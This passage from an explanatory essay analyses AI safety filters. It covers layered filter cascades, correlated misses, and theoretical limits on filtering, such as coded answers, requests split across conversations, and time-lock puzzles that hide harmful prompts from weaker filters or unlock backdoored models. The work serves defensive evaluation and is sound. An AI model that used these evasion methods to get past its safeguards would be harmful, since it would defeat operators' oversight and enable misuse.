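A cascade can remove many of these false alarms. Suppose the second filter in the 1% example catches 90% of the attacks that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless requests. It then flags about 88 attacks and about 100 harmless requests, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. Overall recall falls from 97.5% to about 88%.

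This works only if the second filter's 1% false-alarm rate also holds for the harmless messages that the first filter flagged. If both filters react to words like "ignore" and "override", the second might flag half of those messages. About 5,000 false alarms would remain, and fewer than 2% of the final alarms would be real. Operators should therefore test the second filter on the first one's false alarms, because a test on ordinary messages could make the pair look far better than it is.

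Operators can also block anything that either filter flags, which catches more attacks but adds false alarms. If each filter misses 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. More generally, if each misses a share *m*:

*share missed by both = m² + φm(1 − m)*

Here φ (phi) is the correlation between the filters' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences, in which φ was between 0.30 and 0.75 for all 15 pairs that the researchers could measure. At these correlations, two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would both miss 3.7% to 7.8% of them, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

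Filters can miss the same attacks even if they work in completely different ways, because some attacks are harder to catch. Suppose half of all attacks are so crude that two filters both catch all of them, and each filter independently misses 20% of the rest. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall, but 2% get past both (0.5 × 0.2²), twice the 1% expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

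*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) found evidence of this effect. Accounting for how easily the unprotected model gave each harmful answer removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than guard models. The study also shows why operators should test the whole combination. Together, the safeguards refused 83% of the harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from measurements of the individual safeguards.

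A check that uses different information is more likely to make different mistakes. The wholesaler could compare a sender's address with the customer record, which a text filter doesn't have access to, so an email that gets past the filter has no particular advantage against the address check. The earlier test did not cover this kind of check, since none of its seven defences was a set of handwritten rules.

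### Codes and split requests

According to several mathematical results, filters would make some mistakes however well engineers designed them. How much these results matter in practice depends on their assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) first considers models that write computer programs. A filter that blocked every harmful program and no harmless one would have to determine how each program behaves. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computer science, implies that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as a sign that the problem is hard in practice too.

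The argument about coded answers also covers text of limited length. It assumes that the model can write its answer in any code the user describes, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the reader can decode it. The filter has access only to the answer, not to the code. Any harmless sentence stands for a forbidden one in some code, and the filter can't rule that code out, so it has to block every sentence or none.

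A filter that also reads the user's request has more information to use. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's exchange classifier.

They also argue that a user can split a forbidden goal into permitted parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. Suppose the wholesaler lets staff look up one customer's order at a time but forbids copying the whole customer list. An employee planning to join a competitor could assemble the list by looking up every customer over several months. A filter that judges one answer at a time would not block any of these lookups.

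The proof relies on the fact that any text can be split into smaller pieces, down to single letters, and a filter that banned every letter would make the model useless. In theory, a model could leak any text even through a filter that allowed only two different answers, because each answer could convey one yes-or-no fact about the text. This assumes that the model follows complicated instructions perfectly and that no input filter blocks them.

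However, Glukhov and colleagues point out that the user must know how the parts fit together. Someone who can ask for the right letters in the right order already has the text. Splitting can also be slow. If each character takes eight yes-or-no answers, a 3,000-character page would take 24,000, and a limit on requests could stop the user long before the end.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), a follow-up, argues that developers should measure how much a set of answers helps someone work out forbidden information. It concludes that any proper defence makes the model less useful to honest users. The wholesaler could catch the departing employee by limiting how many customers each person looks up per month, but the limit would sometimes inconvenience a busy salesperson.

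### Filters with less computing power than the model

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that uses much less computation than the model it protects. Their main result uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

In a toy version of the puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The puzzle's maker, who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, can use Euler's theorem to replace the ten squarings with one short calculation, 2⁴ = 16. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, there is no known practical shortcut on ordinary computers for a solver who doesn't know them. Extra processors don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Cryptographers assume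 that no shortcut exists but haven't proved it.

The proof pairs a program that writes prompts with a modified model that answers them. The program hides a harmful request in a puzzle that looks like random digits. It then generates a prompt with a language model, using those digits in place of the random numbers that the model normally uses to choose its words, so the prompt reads like any other. The modified model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish it from real random digits, so it can block these prompts only about as often as it blocks ordinary ones.

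Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes too far in saying that the results should hold for any filter-based system. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture by Gluch, explain that the theorem proves that a harmful version of any model exists, but not that the model a company runs has this weakness. The attacker needs no secret from the model's maker, but someone must have built the unlocking behaviour into the model.

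The theorem also requires the model to have much more computing power than the filter. If the model can take *t* steps one after another, the theorem covers filters limited to far fewer than *t*^ε steps, where ε is some number between 0 and 1. For example, if *t* is a million and ε is 0.5, the limit is 1,000 steps. The theorem may not cover a filter that uses a tenth of the model's computing power.

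The theorem in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) shows that filters much weaker than the model can fail. It doesn't show that a filter must be as powerful as the model, so it doesn't establish the conclusion in the paper's final version that companies must spend at least as much on safety as on capability. Marinov and Fitzgerald point out that even an equally powerful filter might be fooled.

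In the 2025 paper, Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the result that rest on different assumptions. They show that even much more powerful filters fail if the model shares a secret key with the attacker or publishes a key for attackers to use. Their result for output filters holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it assumes that the harm becomes apparent only after a computation too long for the filter to carry out. They give the example of a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build if harm is easy to recognise. Violations of the wholesaler's rule against sending one customer's orders to another are probably easy to recognise.

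Ball and colleagues defend their unusual model by pointing out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum software that had once seemed theoretical. There is some evidence that this can happen with filters too. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers inspired by the theorem got forbidden answers from Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in 2025, using a much simpler method that also exploited the gap between filter and model. The gap can therefore matter in real products, though developers may still be able to narrow it.

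The theorem matters most to self-hosters who download models from unknown sources. If someone tampered with a model before the download, a small filter can't be guaranteed to contain it.

### Worst cases and expected losses

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that if a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists only if some algorithm can decide, for every text, whether the policy forbids it. Otherwise, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

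But a filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. It could allow a long list of harmless answers that covers 99.9% of what honest users need, and block everything else. It would wrongly block infinitely many texts, yet honest users would run into a mistake only once in 1,000 answers. The theorem therefore sets no minimum for the average error rate. It also doesn't apply to a model with a limit on the length of its answers, although finding the perfect filter for such a model could be extremely difficult.

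Amer and colleagues also identify a case where perfect enforcement is practical. A program that monitors every action an agent takes, and can stop each one, can enforce a fixed list of forbidden actions exactly. The wholesaler could use this method to block every attempt to delete an order record without judging any text, but not to decide whether an email is misleading.

Other 2026 work looks for weaknesses in existing filters or extends the theory:

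- *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) proved that every classifier it tested had gaps, including one based on Llama 3.1 8B. It searched the numbers inside each classifier, so some gaps may not correspond to text that anyone could type.
- *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) extends the cryptographic argument to probes, but leaves a key step as a conjecture.
- *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates Ball and colleagues' output result in a more general framework.

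A gap in a filter matters to an operator only to the extent that attackers use it to cause harm. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the share of requests that come from attackers, σ is the attackers' success rate and λ is the minimum loss from a successful attack. The impossibility results imply that σ can't always be zero, but they don't establish whether it is 5% or 60%.

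Suppose a million requests include 100 attacks, and a filter reduces the attacks' success rate from 60% to 5%, preventing 55 successful attacks. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 9,999 harmless requests, at a cost of £1 each in lost time, or £9,999 in total. The filter is well worth running if a successful attack costs £2,000, because it prevents £110,000 in losses, but not if a successful attack costs £100, because it then prevents only £5,500.

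A filter's success rate has to be measured on the kind of attack the operator faces. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of one set of violations but 46% of the prompt injections in AgentDojo, with similar false alarm rates.

It also changes as attackers learn. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) therefore proposes comparing how long it takes to get past a safeguard with how long people who want to cause harm are willing to keep trying. This comparison would largely determine how much the impossibility results matter in practice. A filter with provable gaps can still prevent most abuse if most attackers give up before they find a gap, but it prevents little if most persist until they find one or can copy a working attack from someone else.

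Suppose there are 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 900 would spend up to an hour trying to defeat a filter, 90 up to ten hours and 10 up to 100 hours. A filter that takes 30 hours to defeat would stop 990 of them if each had to find their own attack. If one of the other ten published a method that anyone could use in ten minutes, the filter might stop almost nobody until its maker fixed the gap.

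Anthropic and AISI have measured how long skilled testers take to defeat a filter, but no one seems to have published figures on how long real attackers keep trying. A provider could estimate this from its logs by counting the attempts people make after their first flag, and how often a new attack spreads to other accounts before the provider blocks it. The provider couldn't tell from its logs whether people who gave up had moved to another service.
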